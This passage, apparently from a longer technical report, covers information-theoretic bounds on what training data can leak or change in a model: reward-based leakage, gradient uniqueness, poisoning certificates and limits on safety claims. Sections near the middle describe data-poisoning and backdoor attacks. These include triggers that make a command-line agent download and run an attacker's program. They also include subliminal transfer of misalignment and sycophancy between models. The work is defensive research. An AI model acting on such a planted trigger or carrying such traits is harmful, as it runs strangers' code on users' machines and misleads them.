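That update came from reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the grader only marks each answer right or wrong, the number of answers it marks limits how much the model can learn about the grader.

Let G be everything private about the grader, such as an answer key or a rater's preferences. Let R₁, …, R_n be the n binary rewards, and let Z be everything else that goes into training: the starting model, the prompts and all the random choices. Assume that Z is independent of G. The final weights W are a function of the rewards and Z, so

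I(G; W) ≤ I(G; R₁, …, R_n, Z) = I(G; R₁, …, R_n | Z) ≤ n bits

The first step holds because computing the weights from the rewards and Z can't add information about G. The equality holds because Z is independent of G. The last step holds because n yes-or-no values have at most 2ⁿ combinations, and so at most n bits of entropy. The argument still holds if the model adapts its answers to earlier rewards, because Z and those rewards determine its next answer.

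The same count limits the worst case. For any given Z, the run can end in at most 2ⁿ different sets of weights, so the Bayes capacity is at most 2ⁿ. The average leakage can be much lower than n bits. For example, if only 1 answer in 100 earns a reward, each reward signal carries at most about 0.08 bits on average.

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* applies this kind of count to real runs. In one experiment, a model answered about 10,000 mathematics problems 32 times each, so the rewards carried at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on 5.3 million answers, so its rewards carried at most 5.3 million bits, less than a megabyte.

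The assumptions behind the limit are easy to break.

- A grader that gives scores from 0 to 255 can reveal 8 bits per answer, and one that writes comments can reveal far more.
- If the grader's owner also writes the prompts, the prompts can reveal things about the grader that no count of rewards includes. The same goes for files or web pages that the model reads while it works on a task.
- Every further use of the grader counts. A developer who picks the best of 16 saved models by consulting the same answer key adds up to 4 bits.
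- The starting model must not already depend on G, as it would if the answer key had leaked into its original training data.

The limit also applies only to information from the grader, not to what the model learns about the prompts or how strongly training reinforces something the model could already produce. Tan and colleagues tested this by training the same kind of adapter with supervised fine-tuning, where the model learned to predict each correct answer word for word, and with reinforcement learning, where it tried eight answers to each question and received a reward only for correct ones. On three-digit addition, both methods reached about 94% accuracy. Supervised training stored about 193 bits specific to its 2,000 examples, and reinforcement learning stored about 57. The model already got most sums right, so during reinforcement learning it often produced the exact training answer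 and was rewarded for it.

The result was different for secrets that the model was unlikely to guess. Tan and colleagues planted questions whose answers were random codes. Supervised training stored 92% of the bits of two-digit codes and 60% of the bits of eight-digit ones, while reinforcement learning stored none of either. An eight-digit code that appeared 16 times got 384 guesses over three passes. The chance that any of them would match was only about 1 in 250,000, so the rewards carried almost no information. For the two-digit codes, the limit was the training method rather than the rewards. A single rewarded guess identifies the code, and the model guessed one code correctly 10 times in 1,536 attempts, yet training barely raised that code's probability. Reinforcement learning can therefore learn much less than an ideal learner could from the same rewards.

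A small number of bits can still have a large effect on behaviour, as the 13-number update shows. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) argues that this happens when all of the bits concern the task.

### Gradient uniqueness

Budgets and ceilings apply before anyone looks at a particular model. An audit examines an actual training run to find which examples left the most information in the weights.

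*Gradient uniqueness* is a score for this purpose, from Abdelghafar, Aliakbarpour and Jermaine (2025), in *Auditing Information Disclosure During LLM-Scale Gradient Descent Using Gradient Uniqueness*. It measures how much an example's gradient stands out from the others at the same step. For a gradient g_j, the score is

g_jᵀ S⁻¹ g_j, where S = Σ_{k≠j} g_k g_kᵀ + λI

and λ is a small positive constant. With a single weight, this is the squared gradient divided by the sum of the other squared gradients plus λ. Suppose five examples have gradients of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 4, and λ = 1. The last example scores 16/(4 + 1) = 3.2, and each of the others scores 1/(19 + 1) = 0.05. With many weights, direction matters as well, and a short gradient can score highly if it points where no other gradient does.

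For a model with P weights, S has P rows and P columns, so nobody could compute the formula directly for a large model. Abdelghafar and colleagues use an equivalent formula that needs only the inner products between the gradients in a batch, which form a 16 by 16 table for a batch of 16. Adding the score to GPT-2's training, with 124 million weights, made each step only about 12% slower.

The secret is whether example j was in the training set. By a chain rule, the information that the final weights carry about this secret is at most the sum, over all steps, of what each batch gradient reveals to someone who knows the weights at that step. Each term is the drop in the batch gradient's entropy from knowing whether the example was included. Computing these entropies exactly is impractical, so Abdelghafar and colleagues assume that the batch gradient is Gaussian. Under this assumption, their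 bound on the information rises with the example's total score.

One justification for the Gaussian assumption is that a Gaussian has the highest entropy of any distribution with the same covariance. This gives an upper bound on a single entropy, but the formula subtracts some entropies from others, and overestimating one that it subtracts makes the result too small. The Gaussian step is therefore an approximation, and the score is not a proven upper bound on leakage.

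Adding the constant λ to the variance in every direction is equivalent to adding noise to the gradient. Ordinary training doesn't add this noise, so an observer with exact weights could learn more than the formula allows, just as the observer of the one-weight model recovered x from an influence of 0.0005. The value of λ also strongly affects the scores in large models, because the other 15 gradients in a batch of 16 span at most 15 of GPT-2's 124 million dimensions, and any part of a gradient outside those 15 counts in proportion to 1/λ. The batch also has to represent all the data that might have been in the training set.

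Tests suggest that the score still ranks examples well. Abdelghafar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on 200 well-known facts and 200 absurd claims, including one that spaghetti grows in underwater caves. They then gave the model the first 12 tokens of a sentence and checked whether it completed the sentence exactly. It did so for all of the 20 highest-scoring sentences and for 35 of the top 40. It completed only 7 of the top 20 ranked by counterfactual memorisation, an older measure that requires training many models with and without each example. In two random samples of 20, it completed 5 and 9.

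All 20 of the top sentences were absurd claims, but the score appears to do more than separate the absurd from the familiar. The two random samples probably contained about 20 absurd claims, and the model completed 11 of them, so a typical absurd claim had roughly an even chance of extraction.

In a second test, with a GPT-2 model trained on news articles for 100 epochs, extraction generally became more successful as scores rose. The exception was the group with the highest scores, which had a success rate of 70%, compared with nearly 90% for the next group. Abdelghafar and colleagues suggest that their attack was too weak to use all the information in the weights. That may be right, but an error in the score could also explain the drop.

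The score measures how much a particular copy of a sentence contributed to the model, so a model may still be able to recite a sentence whose score is low. For example, the date of the Battle of Waterloo appears in so many documents that one more copy barely changes the weights, and the model will be able to give the date with or without it.

### What a successful attack proves

Many audits attack the model, and a successful attack proves that the model leaks at least a certain amount. Suppose an attacker starts from even odds and correctly guesses whether a record was in the training set 84% of the time. The PAC Privacy inequality then shows that the model carries at least 1/4 nat of information about the dataset. In the usual test for differential privacy, where the two datasets differ in that one record, an accuracy of 84% also rules out any ε below about 1.66 when δ is negligible. Because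 the measured accuracy has a margin of error, an auditor who sees 840 correct guesses out of 1,000 can be 95% confident only that the true rate is at least about 82%, which lowers the proven leakage to 0.22 nats.

A failed attack proves very little, because a better one might succeed, as happened in the experiments on reconstructing handwritten digits. Tan and colleagues make the same point about LoRA. Several studies have found that adapters leak less than fully trained models, but the results depend on the attack, and researchers keep finding stronger attacks.

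Planting random secrets in the training data makes the lower bound more precise, because the auditor knows exactly how unlikely each secret was. A random two-digit code takes 6.6 bits to write down. If the trained model gives the right code a probability of 1/2, the code takes only 1 bit with the model's help, so the model has stored 5.6 bits of it. The auditor can measure this without waiting for the model to produce the code. But planting secrets changes the training data, and the result applies only to secrets like the planted ones and to the questions the auditor asked.

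The amount of information that an attack recovers can be far below the ceiling on what a model could store. In the experiment with eight-digit codes, Tan and colleagues planted 36 codes with a total of about 950 bits, and supervised training stored about 570 of those bits. The adapter had 2.2 million weights, which at 16 bits each could hold 35 million bits, about 60,000 times as much. The adapter held somewhere between 570 and 35 million bits about its training data.

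## What untrusted data can do to behaviour: certificates and attacks

A document that contains no secrets can still change how a model behaves. Anyone can publish web pages for a developer's crawler to collect, and a dishonest contractor can mislabel examples. Security researchers call planting or altering training data to change a model "data poisoning". Poisoning threatens integrity rather than confidentiality, but some of the same mathematics applies. If a change to the data barely affects the probability distribution over trained models, it can barely affect the probability of any behaviour.

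### A bound from differential privacy

Let S be the set of outcomes in which the model does something bad, such as running a stranger's command. Let p be the probability of S when the developer trains on clean data D. An attacker then changes k units of data, which produces a poisoned dataset D_k. Applying the definition of differential privacy once for each changed unit, as in group privacy, gives

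Pr[M(D_k) ∈ S] ≤ e^(kε) · p + δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1)

Training a model and then prompting it is a single random procedure, so the bound also covers one answer to one prompt, even if the prompt contains the attacker's secret phrase. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) cites Ma and colleagues as having used the same property in 2019 to certify a classifier's accuracy.

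Suppose p is one in a million, ε is 2 and δ is about 10⁻¹⁰, small enough to ignore here. The middle column of the table gives the bound. The last column gives a tighter bound, for training that hides the data exactly as well as a single release with Gaussian noise.

| Units changed | Bound from ε | Bound for Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0007% | 0.0005% |
| 3 | 0.04% | 0.009% |
| 5 | 2.2% | 0.1% |
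| 7 | None | 0.7% |
| 10 | None | 7% |
| 15 | None | 58% |

At seven changed units, e^(kε)p is 1.2, so the bound is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. The Gaussian column comes from shifting a bell curve. For these values of ε and δ, each changed unit can shift it by about a third of its standard deviation. An event with probability one in a million lies 4.75 standard deviations out, so seven changes can bring it to about 2.4. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) does a tighter calculation for DP-SGD itself, treating added and removed examples separately. The improvement is useful, but it only roughly doubles the number of changes a developer can tolerate, which still doesn't reach the hundreds.

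To tolerate 250 changed units, ε must be below ln(1,000,000)/250, or about 0.055, and even at 0.055 the bound is 94%. Keeping the chance below 1% requires an ε of about 0.037. Google's VaultGemma has an ε of 2.0. The allowance δ must also be very small, because with 250 changes and ε = 0.055 the formula multiplies it by about 17 million. A δ of 10⁻⁵ would make the bound useless whatever p was.

The bound is also useful only if p is tiny. If clean training produces the behaviour one time in a hundred, three changed units are enough to make the bound vacuous at ε = 2. A developer can't measure a p of one in a million by training models repeatedly, so they would need another argument that p is that small.

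Private training may well stop many attacks even when the bound is too weak to guarantee it. For example, it kept GPT-2 from learning invented facts, although the group privacy bound didn't rule out the model learning them.

### Abstract Gradient Training

Differential privacy gives one guarantee for every possible dataset, and it needs noise. Another approach is to follow one particular training run and work out all the weights an attacker could have caused. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method for this called Abstract Gradient Training. It keeps a lowest and a highest possible value for every weight. The two values start equal, and each training step updates them.

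1. For every example in the batch, find the lowest and highest gradient that any weights within the current limits could give.
2. Work out how much further the attacker could push the total by altering the n most damaging examples in the batch.
3. Subtract η times the highest average gradient from each weight's lower limit, and η times the lowest from its upper limit.

The limits define a box that contains every model the attacker could have produced. After training, the program checks whether all the models in the box give the same answer to a question. If they do, it certifies the answer.

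The one-weight model with loss ½(w − x)² can be worked out by hand. It starts at w = 0 and trains on x = 1 three times, with learning rate η = 0.1. The attacker may move each x by up to 0.5, so x lies between 0.5 and 1.5. The gradient is w − x, which is lowest when w is lowest and x is highest.

| Step | Gradient limits | New limits on w | Weights an attacker can really reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5 to −0.5 | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.05 to 0.15 |
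| 2 | −1.45 to −0.35 | 0.085 to 0.295 | 0.095 to 0.285 |
| 3 | −1.415 to −0.205 | 0.1055 to 0.4365 | 0.1355 to 0.4065 |

Suppose the model answers "yes" whenever w is above 0.1. The whole final interval is above 0.1, so the method certifies that answer. If the threshold were 0.12, the method couldn't certify the answer, even though no permitted attack can bring w below 0.1355. Its certificates are always correct, but it can fail to certify a safe model.

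The computed interval is too wide because step 3 combines the lowest weight with the gradient at the highest weight, and w can't have both values at once. As a result, the calculation enlarges earlier differences by a tenth at each update, when the update actually shrinks them by a tenth. After 50 updates the computed interval would be 116 wide, while the attacker could move w over a range of just under 1.

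Better arithmetic gives tighter limits but takes longer. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) encoded an entire training run as one optimisation problem. For a model with 10 weights and 128 training points, one of which might have the wrong label, interval arithmetic gave limits with a total width of 340 in about two seconds. The exact method reduced the width to 15 but took 54 minutes.

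With intervals alone, the method can handle small neural networks, usually in less than twice the normal training time. The networks in the tests included:

- a network with one hidden layer of 50 neurons, which predicted household electricity use
- an image classifier with two convolutional layers and a layer of 100 neurons, of which only the final layer was fine-tuned on eye scans
- a steering network for a car, with four convolutional layers, of which only the later, fully connected layers were fine-tuned.

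For the eye scans, each batch of 6,000 contained 3,000 pictures of a disease the classifier hadn't seen. The certified accuracy fell to that of the classifier before fine-tuning when about 600 of those 3,000 labels were open to attack. This is a strong result for wrong labels, though it concerns one layer of a small network.

The guarantee assumes that the attacker can't affect the starting weights, the order of the data or settings such as the learning rate. If the attacker can replace examples entirely, the training program must also clip every entry of the gradient, because otherwise an example could have an arbitrarily large effect. Large batches and short runs give the best certificates. According to the 2024 paper, limits on a network's outputs tend to loosen exponentially with depth, so the method is still far from being able to certify the pretraining of a language model.

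### Certificates from voting

Another way to limit an attacker is Deep Partition Aggregation, which trains many models on separate pieces of the data and uses the answer that gets the most votes. Because each example affects only one model, changing k examples can change at most k votes. An answer with V₁ votes is therefore safe from k changes if the runner-up has V₂ votes and V₁ − V₂ is at least 2k + 1. This method gave stronger certificates than Abstract Gradient Training in every comparison that Sosnin and colleagues made on handwritten digits. However, it needed 3,000 models and about 20 hours of training, compared with a few seconds for Abstract Gradient Training.

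Voting is harder for text, because changing one word changes the context for every word after it. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) have the models vote on each token before any of them moves on to the next. They distinguish stability, which guarantees that the attacker can't change the text at all, from validity, which guarantees that the attacker can't make the models produce a particular harmful text.

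Suppose 20 models vote on the first word of a reply to a dangerous request. "You" gets 13 votes, "To" gets 5 and "Sure" gets 2. Switching four votes from "You" to "To" ties them, so the word is stable against only three changed examples. If "Sure" is the only harmful first word, an attacker has to switch six votes to make it win, so the reply is valid against five changes. For many purposes a user wants validity, since "To" is as harmless as "You".

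In the largest test, Ghitu and Wicker fine-tuned 500 copies of a model with 1 billion weights to call software tools. Each copy was trained on 100 of 50,000 examples. For the median request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples to obtain a different valid tool call. The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. On one graphics processor, an answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3. Using enough processors in parallel would remove this delay but would not reduce the total computation.

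Guarantees are weaker with fewer models. With an ensemble of 20 copies of OLMo-1B trained on human preferences, the first token was stable against one changed example for 95% of prompts, and against nine changed examples for 46%. In practice, the ensemble resisted much larger attacks than the guarantees covered. In one test where an attacker manipulated 10% of the preference data, the attack's success rate was 49% against a single model and 6% against the ensemble.

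The certificate covers only the fine-tuning data. All 500 copies start from the same pretrained model, so a behaviour planted in that model could win every vote.

### Certificates against backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase or a mark on a picture. The attacker changes the training data first and the input later, so a complete certificate has to cover both changes.

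*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* treats training and use as one random procedure. The developer randomises the training, adds noise to the input and returns the most probable answer. Each stage has its own privacy guarantee, and these guarantees combine in the same way as those for successive steps of private training.

Voting fits this scheme. If the system picks one of N separately trained models at random, R changed examples can affect its choice of answer with probability at most R/N. In differential privacy terms, ε is 0 and δ is R/N. With 100 models, 80 voting for one answer and 20 for another, the first answer stays ahead as long as R is below 30, the same limit that counting votes gives. Adding noise to the input extends the certificate to small triggers.

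The paper tested this on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, another collection of small pictures. Certifying DP-SGD this way means training many models to estimate how often each answer occurs, which would take a lot of computation for a language model. The paper also points out that an earlier certificate for DP-SGD did not fully account for how the attacker's influence grows with the number of changed examples, an omission that makes a guarantee look stronger than it is.

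Rose and Oprea let a developer set four limits on the attacker: the number of examples changed, and the size of the changes to their contents, their labels and the final input. Their method trains on random samples of the data with added noise. It covers an attacker who replaces examples but not one who inserts or deletes them.

### Attacks on language models

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their percentage of the training data. Researchers used to describe attacks by the percentage needed, which made large models look safer because even 0.1% of their training data is an enormous amount of text.

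In one experiment, researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and added to the training data 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to teach a model to produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents and succeeded with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-weight models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

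Gibberish is easy to notice and does limited harm. But the number of poisoned examples was also the main factor in two other experiments. In one, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and in the other it made a fine-tuned model comply with harmful requests. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed the poisoned examples into the training data.

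The certificates fall well short of this attack, as the table shows.

| Method | What it protected | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy at ε = 2, with p = one in a million | All of VaultGemma's training | 6 sequences, with a bound of 16% |
| Abstract Gradient Training | The last layer of a small image classifier | About 600 wrong labels per batch of 6,000 |
| Voting by 500 models | Fine-tuning for tool use | 248 examples, for the median request |

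Even the first row overstates the protection that differential privacy gives. VaultGemma's guarantee applies to sequences of 1,024 tokens, but the poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them would fill at least 411 sequences. Voting could in principle protect pretraining as well, but if the 250 documents reached 250 different models, a unanimous answer would survive only if at least 501 models voted, each trained on about 0.2% of the data.

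The consequences are more serious when the model is an agent that can run commands on a user's computer. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned only the pretraining text. They then used clean data to train the models as command-line agents, through supervised examples and reinforcement learning. When the trigger appeared, the agent could download and run a program the attacker controlled.

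With 0.1% of the pretraining text poisoned, the backdoor worked at least once in 32 attempts on 93% of test prompts for the model with 4 billion weights, 52% for the model with 1.7 billion and 13% for the model with 600 million. This measure is reasonable for an attacker who needs to succeed only once, but the 93% figure is compatible with an average success rate as low as 8% per attempt. A different kind of trigger worked on only about 10% of prompts with the largest model.

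This attack used far more poison than the gibberish attack, about 100 million tokens rather than 420,000. The largest model still ran the attacker's command on some prompts at a poisoning rate of 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens. Ordinary testing wouldn't have revealed the problem. The poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for a clean one. On prompts without the trigger, the poisoned agents produced the command in at most 0.06% of attempts.

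### Subliminal learning

The attacks so far rely on documents that contain the unwanted behaviour in some form, so a good enough filter might find them. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) showed that a model can pick up a trait from data that has no apparent connection to it.

Researchers instructed one copy of a language model, the teacher, to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. A program discarded anything not in a strict numerical format, and a second copy of the original model, the student, trained on the rest. Afterwards the student named owls as its favourite animal much more often. The same happened with other animals and with trees. Misalignment also passed from teacher to student, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Traits also passed through computer code and step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems.

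Neither the researchers nor the language models they asked to inspect the data could reliably find the traits in it. The trait usually didn't transfer when the student came from a different base model. For example, numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher affected a GPT-4.1 nano student but not one based on Qwen2.5. This suggests that the numbers contain patterns specific to one model rather than a meaning that any reader could learn.

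#### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues proved that if the teacher and student share their initial weights, one small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs can't move the student away from the teacher. The reason is simplest for squared error. Let d be the change that gave the teacher its trait, and let the matrix J describe how the outputs on some unrelated inputs respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's and student's outputs differ by about Jd, so a gradient step changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJd. The component of this step along d has the sign of

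dᵀ · ηJᵀJd = η|Jd|²

and a square can't be negative. The component is zero only if the outputs on those inputs don't respond to the teacher's change at all.

For example, suppose a model has two weights, u and v. The weight u sets the model's preference for owls, and its output on a question about numbers is u + 2v. The teacher and student both start with u = v = 0. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises its u to 0.1, so its answer to the number question becomes 0.1. The student trains only to match that answer. With a learning rate of η = 0.1 and half the squared error as the loss, its first step adds 0.01 to u and 0.02 to v. This slightly increases the student's preference for owls, even though its training included no questions about them.

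If the student instead starts at u = 0 and v = 0.2, its first answer is 0.4, which is too high, so training lowers both weights and u becomes −0.03. The same training data therefore reduces this student's preference for owls.

The theorem covers a single small step and the overall direction of movement. It doesn't predict how strong a trait will become after thousands of steps.

#### Mechanism and detection

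Later work has examined how the transfer happens in a small image classifier with extra outputs that have no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to recognise handwritten digits. A student with the same initial weights then learns to match the teacher's extra outputs on random noise alone, yet it recognises digits much better than chance. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, attribute this to the layers that both kinds of output share. Matching the extra outputs changes those layers in ways that also improve the digit outputs. Their analysis predicts that more extra outputs will carry more of the skill, and that noise will work better than structured pictures because it exercises more of the shared layers. Their experiments agreed with both predictions. The strict guarantee again holds only for an idealised single step.

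Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, trained student models to match a teacher's output probabilities, but left a name the teacher favoured out of the training loss. The student's probability for that name still rose to 0.40 on average, about 2,500 times its earlier value. The preference passed through words whose output-layer vectors were similar to the name's, and this route worked even when teacher and student didn't share initial weights. Editing the name's vector to separate it from its neighbours stopped the transfer.

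Madl also tested sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user who is wrong. The student acquired about 63% of the teacher's effect even when the loss excluded words of agreement and correction. The trait passed mainly through the inner layers, and four different audits missed it. In the small image classifier, by contrast, a measurement taken before training predicted the amount of transfer with a rank correlation of about 0.95. A test that works for one route can therefore miss transfer through another.

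Most ways of removing a subliminal trait require knowing what it is. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, avoid this requirement by having one teacher write datasets for several tasks. They fine-tune a copy of the base model on each dataset and look for a change that is nearly the same in every copy. Suppose three updates contain 1.1, 0.8 and 1.1 units of a trait, and 2, 6 and 10 units of some skill. The average update contains six times as much of the skill as of the trait. Dividing each average by its variance makes the trait stand out, with 50 for the trait and about 0.56 for the skill.

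A developer can then exaggerate the change to see what it does, or remove it. On a 7-billion-weight model with a preference for certain animals, the method found the preferences and suppressed them with almost no loss in task performance. However, it always returns some direction, even when there is no trait to find. It can also miss a trait that varies a lot between tasks. Egan and colleagues consider that failure mostly harmless because such a trait won't appear reliably. Their argument is reasonable for preferences but weak for backdoors, since a backdoor may need to work only once.

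Bounds that count changed examples also work poorly for subliminal learning. If the teacher wrote the whole dataset, every example may carry a little of the trait, so k is the size of the dataset. With 10,000 examples and an ε of only 0.01, the factor e^(kε) is e^100. Differential privacy is meant to let a model learn patterns that run through all of its data, which here include the trait.

### Bits don't measure harm

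An attacker can do a lot of damage by passing only a little information through training. Suppose the only uncertainty is whether the attacker added the documents, and training always produces model A without them and model B with them.

| Data | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 0 |
| Poisoned | 0 | 1 |

The Bayes capacity is 2, so the weights reveal at most one bit. The table and every leakage measure we compute from it would be the same if model B wrote "colour" where model A writes "color", or if model B gave strangers control of its users' computers.

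Leakage measures depend on how well an observer can use the output to tell the possible inputs apart. Swapping the names of the two models doesn't affect that, but it matters greatly to the users. Similarly, in the owl experiment, a teacher that passes on either a love of owls or misalignment sends one bit, the same amount as a teacher that passes on either a love of owls or a love of oak trees.

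Very small leakage does limit harm. As shown earlier, changing the data can't alter the probability of any set of models by more than K − 1, whatever those models do. How small the leakage must be depends on how much harm a bad model could do. For example, if poisoning produces a disastrous model in one training run in a thousand, K is 1.001 and the leakage is only about 0.0014 bits.

#### Can a gain function include the harm?

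The natural reply is that gain functions already have room for consequences, because we can measure an observer's profit in money or in lives.

This works for confidentiality, except that the usual multiplicative leakage still ignores the stakes. If a correct guess opens a safe, the program that reports a secret bit truthfully three times in four raises the observer's chance of opening it from 1/2 to 3/4. The observer's expected gain rises by £25 if the safe holds £100 and by £250,000 if it holds £1 million, but in both cases it is multiplied by 1.5. Additive leakage includes the stakes, but Bayes capacity can't, because it takes the worst case over all non-negative gain functions.

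The reply fails for integrity. Suppose an attacker has poisoned the data with probability 1/2 and gains £1 million by exploiting a poisoned model. Trying costs nothing, so the attacker will always try. The attacker's expected gain is £500,000 both before and after seeing the model, so the leakage is zero. The leakage is zero both for the table above, where poisoning always works, and for a training method that ignores the poison completely, because a gain function g(w, x) depends on the guess and the data but not on the model that training produced. A more elaborate gain function of the same kind wouldn't help, since renaming the models never changes the expected gain.

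The harm has to be a function of the result itself. Let h(y) be the damage that model y would do. For data x, the expected damage is

Σ_y C(y|x) · h(y)

and the attacker picks the x that makes this as large as possible. This is a measure of risk, not of leakage, but bounds on the channel still apply to it. If δ is zero, differential privacy multiplies the expected damage by at most e^(kε) when k units change. For a one-in-a-million chance of a £1 billion loss, the expected damage on clean data is £1,000. With ε = 2, three changed units can raise it to at most about £403,000, and six to about £163 million.

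Someone still has to write down h. Ghitu and Wicker could do this for tool calls because they had a list of the other valid calls and treated all of them as harmful. Writing down h is much harder when nobody knows which trait a teacher has passed on. A developer can avoid listing harmful behaviours by bounding the change in probability of every possible behaviour at once, but the bound must then be small enough for the worst of them.

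## Which safety claims about data these bounds can support

Claims about training data usually concern one finished model. A developer may want to assure a regulator that a certain document did not affect the model, or that no supplier could have tampered with it. The bounds described so far compare two runs of a training procedure. Turning such a bound into a claim requires specifying seven details. Google's guarantee for VaultGemma is a useful example because it specifies all seven.

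| Detail | VaultGemma's guarantee |
|---|---|
| Data covered | The training sequences |
| Unit of change | One sequence of 1,024 tokens |
| Observer or behaviour | Anyone who has the weights, and anything the model does |
| Comparison run | The same training, with that sequence contributing nothing |
| Measure | Differential privacy |
| Number | ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Assumptions | Google trained the model as described, and no observer can predict the noise |

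A claim can sound much stronger than it is if it omits which secret the bound covers. PACZero's budget of zero bits, for instance, applies to a secret choice among 128 subsets, but a reader who doesn't know that will think the records themselves are safe.

The comparison run is easy to overlook, but it determines which records a deletion certificate covers. *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees* (2026) discusses two definitions. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo withdraw their records one after another. One definition compares the model after Cleo's request with a fresh model trained without any of the three, so the certificate covers all three records. The other compares it with the model the same pipeline would have produced if Cleo's record alone had been missing from the start. That pipeline still trained on Ana's and Ben's records before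 unlearning them, so the certificate covers only Cleo's. A developer could publish the same ε and δ in both cases.

The five claims below are ones that developers might plausibly want to make.

### A document made no material difference

Suppose a "material" difference means that the document changes the probability of some behaviour by more than one percentage point. Differential privacy with a negligible δ allows a change of up to (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), so ruling out a material difference requires an ε of at most about 0.02. At VaultGemma's ε of 2, the formula allows a change of 76 points. If training protects the data as well as a single release with Gaussian noise would, the limit is about 13 points, still far above the one-point threshold.

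The same guarantee is strong for rare outcomes. If the chance of correctly guessing an account number is one in a billion without a given training sequence, including that sequence can raise it to at most 7.5 in a billion. Google can therefore claim that one sequence barely helps anyone guess a secret, but the guarantee doesn't rule out a noticeable change in the model's behaviour.

Most models have no such guarantee. Their developers can train again without the document and compare the results. *How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) proposes a way to predict the result without retraining. During training, the program records how the weights would respond if random mixtures of examples counted for less. It can later use these records to predict what the model would have done without a given small set of examples. An error of ε takes roughly 1/ε² times the computation of ordinary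 training, so an error of 0.01 takes about as much computation as 10,000 training runs. The method is therefore worthwhile only for a developer with a very large number of documents to ask about. The proof also assumes that the combined effects of several examples shrink quickly enough, which Gunn checked only in a few experiments with a miniature language model.

All these methods concern the document and not its contents, which other documents may repeat.

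### The model lacks a hazardous body of knowledge

Differential privacy is a poor fit for showing that a model hasn't learned a body of knowledge, because that knowledge may be spread over thousands of documents, and group privacy guarantees become too weak to be useful for more than a handful. Counting bits doesn't help either, because a dangerous recipe of 1,000 tokens takes up at most 16,000 bits, and a model with 8 billion weights can store billions.

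Exact noninterference fits better, and the developer can aim for it by leaving the subject out of the training data, or by confining it to a module and switching the module off. This works only if almost no hazardous documents slip through. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that filtering has to catch nearly everything that gives rise to a capability. If a web crawl contains 100,000 hazardous documents, a classifier that catches 98% of them leaves 2,000. It would have to catch 99.99% to leave only ten.

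Siddiqui and colleagues also warn that models can infer harmful information from harmless data. An experiment with ordinary facts suggests this is a serious problem. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model on Wikipedia and tested it on 3,221 facts, such as the capital of Poland. A fact counted as known only if the model ranked the right answer first for three different wordings. The researchers then removed from the training data every sentence that contained both names from a known fact, plus many sentences that contained only one of them, and trained a new model. Accuracy fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%.

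By these figures, the original model got about 660 facts right. The new model still got about 400 of them right, along with about 160 others, apparently because the filter had removed competing answers. With "Warsaw" removed, for example, the model can answer "Prague" for the capital of the Czech Republic. The filter may have missed some sentences that used unusual names, and a capital city is easier to infer than a laboratory protocol, so the experiment may exaggerate the problem for hazardous knowledge.

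Noninterference supports the claim that the model was never trained on certain sentences. To claim that the model lacks the information in them, a developer also needs tests in which skilled people try to elicit that information, including by training the model further.

### A held-out test did not leak into training

This claim is easier to support, because the data is small, known in advance and not needed for training.

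A bound on mutual information shows how little leakage is tolerable. Suppose a test has n independent questions and the weights carry I nats of information about them. By a standard inequality, the model's average score on the test can exceed its average score on fresh questions of the same kind by at most

√(I / 2n)

For a test of 1,000 questions, keeping the excess below one percentage point requires I to be at most 0.2 nats, which is less than a third of a bit. A developer who uses the test to pick the best of 16 saved models may let in 4 bits, which allows an excess of up to 3.7 points.

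Nobody can measure a third of a bit in billions of weights, so it is better to make the leakage zero, for example by choosing the questions after training. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol for this. The developer first publishes a cryptographic commitment, a short code that fixes the weights without revealing them. An auditor then picks the questions, and the developer proves the committed model's score on them, still without revealing the weights. Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion.

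To show that an existing test was not in the training data, the developer needs a complete record of that data and a way to search it. A search for exact text will miss translated or reworded questions, and a web page that explains an answer may help the model as much as the question itself would. Proving that certain strings were absent therefore doesn't show that the model solved the problems unaided.

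### A data supplier could not install a hidden behaviour

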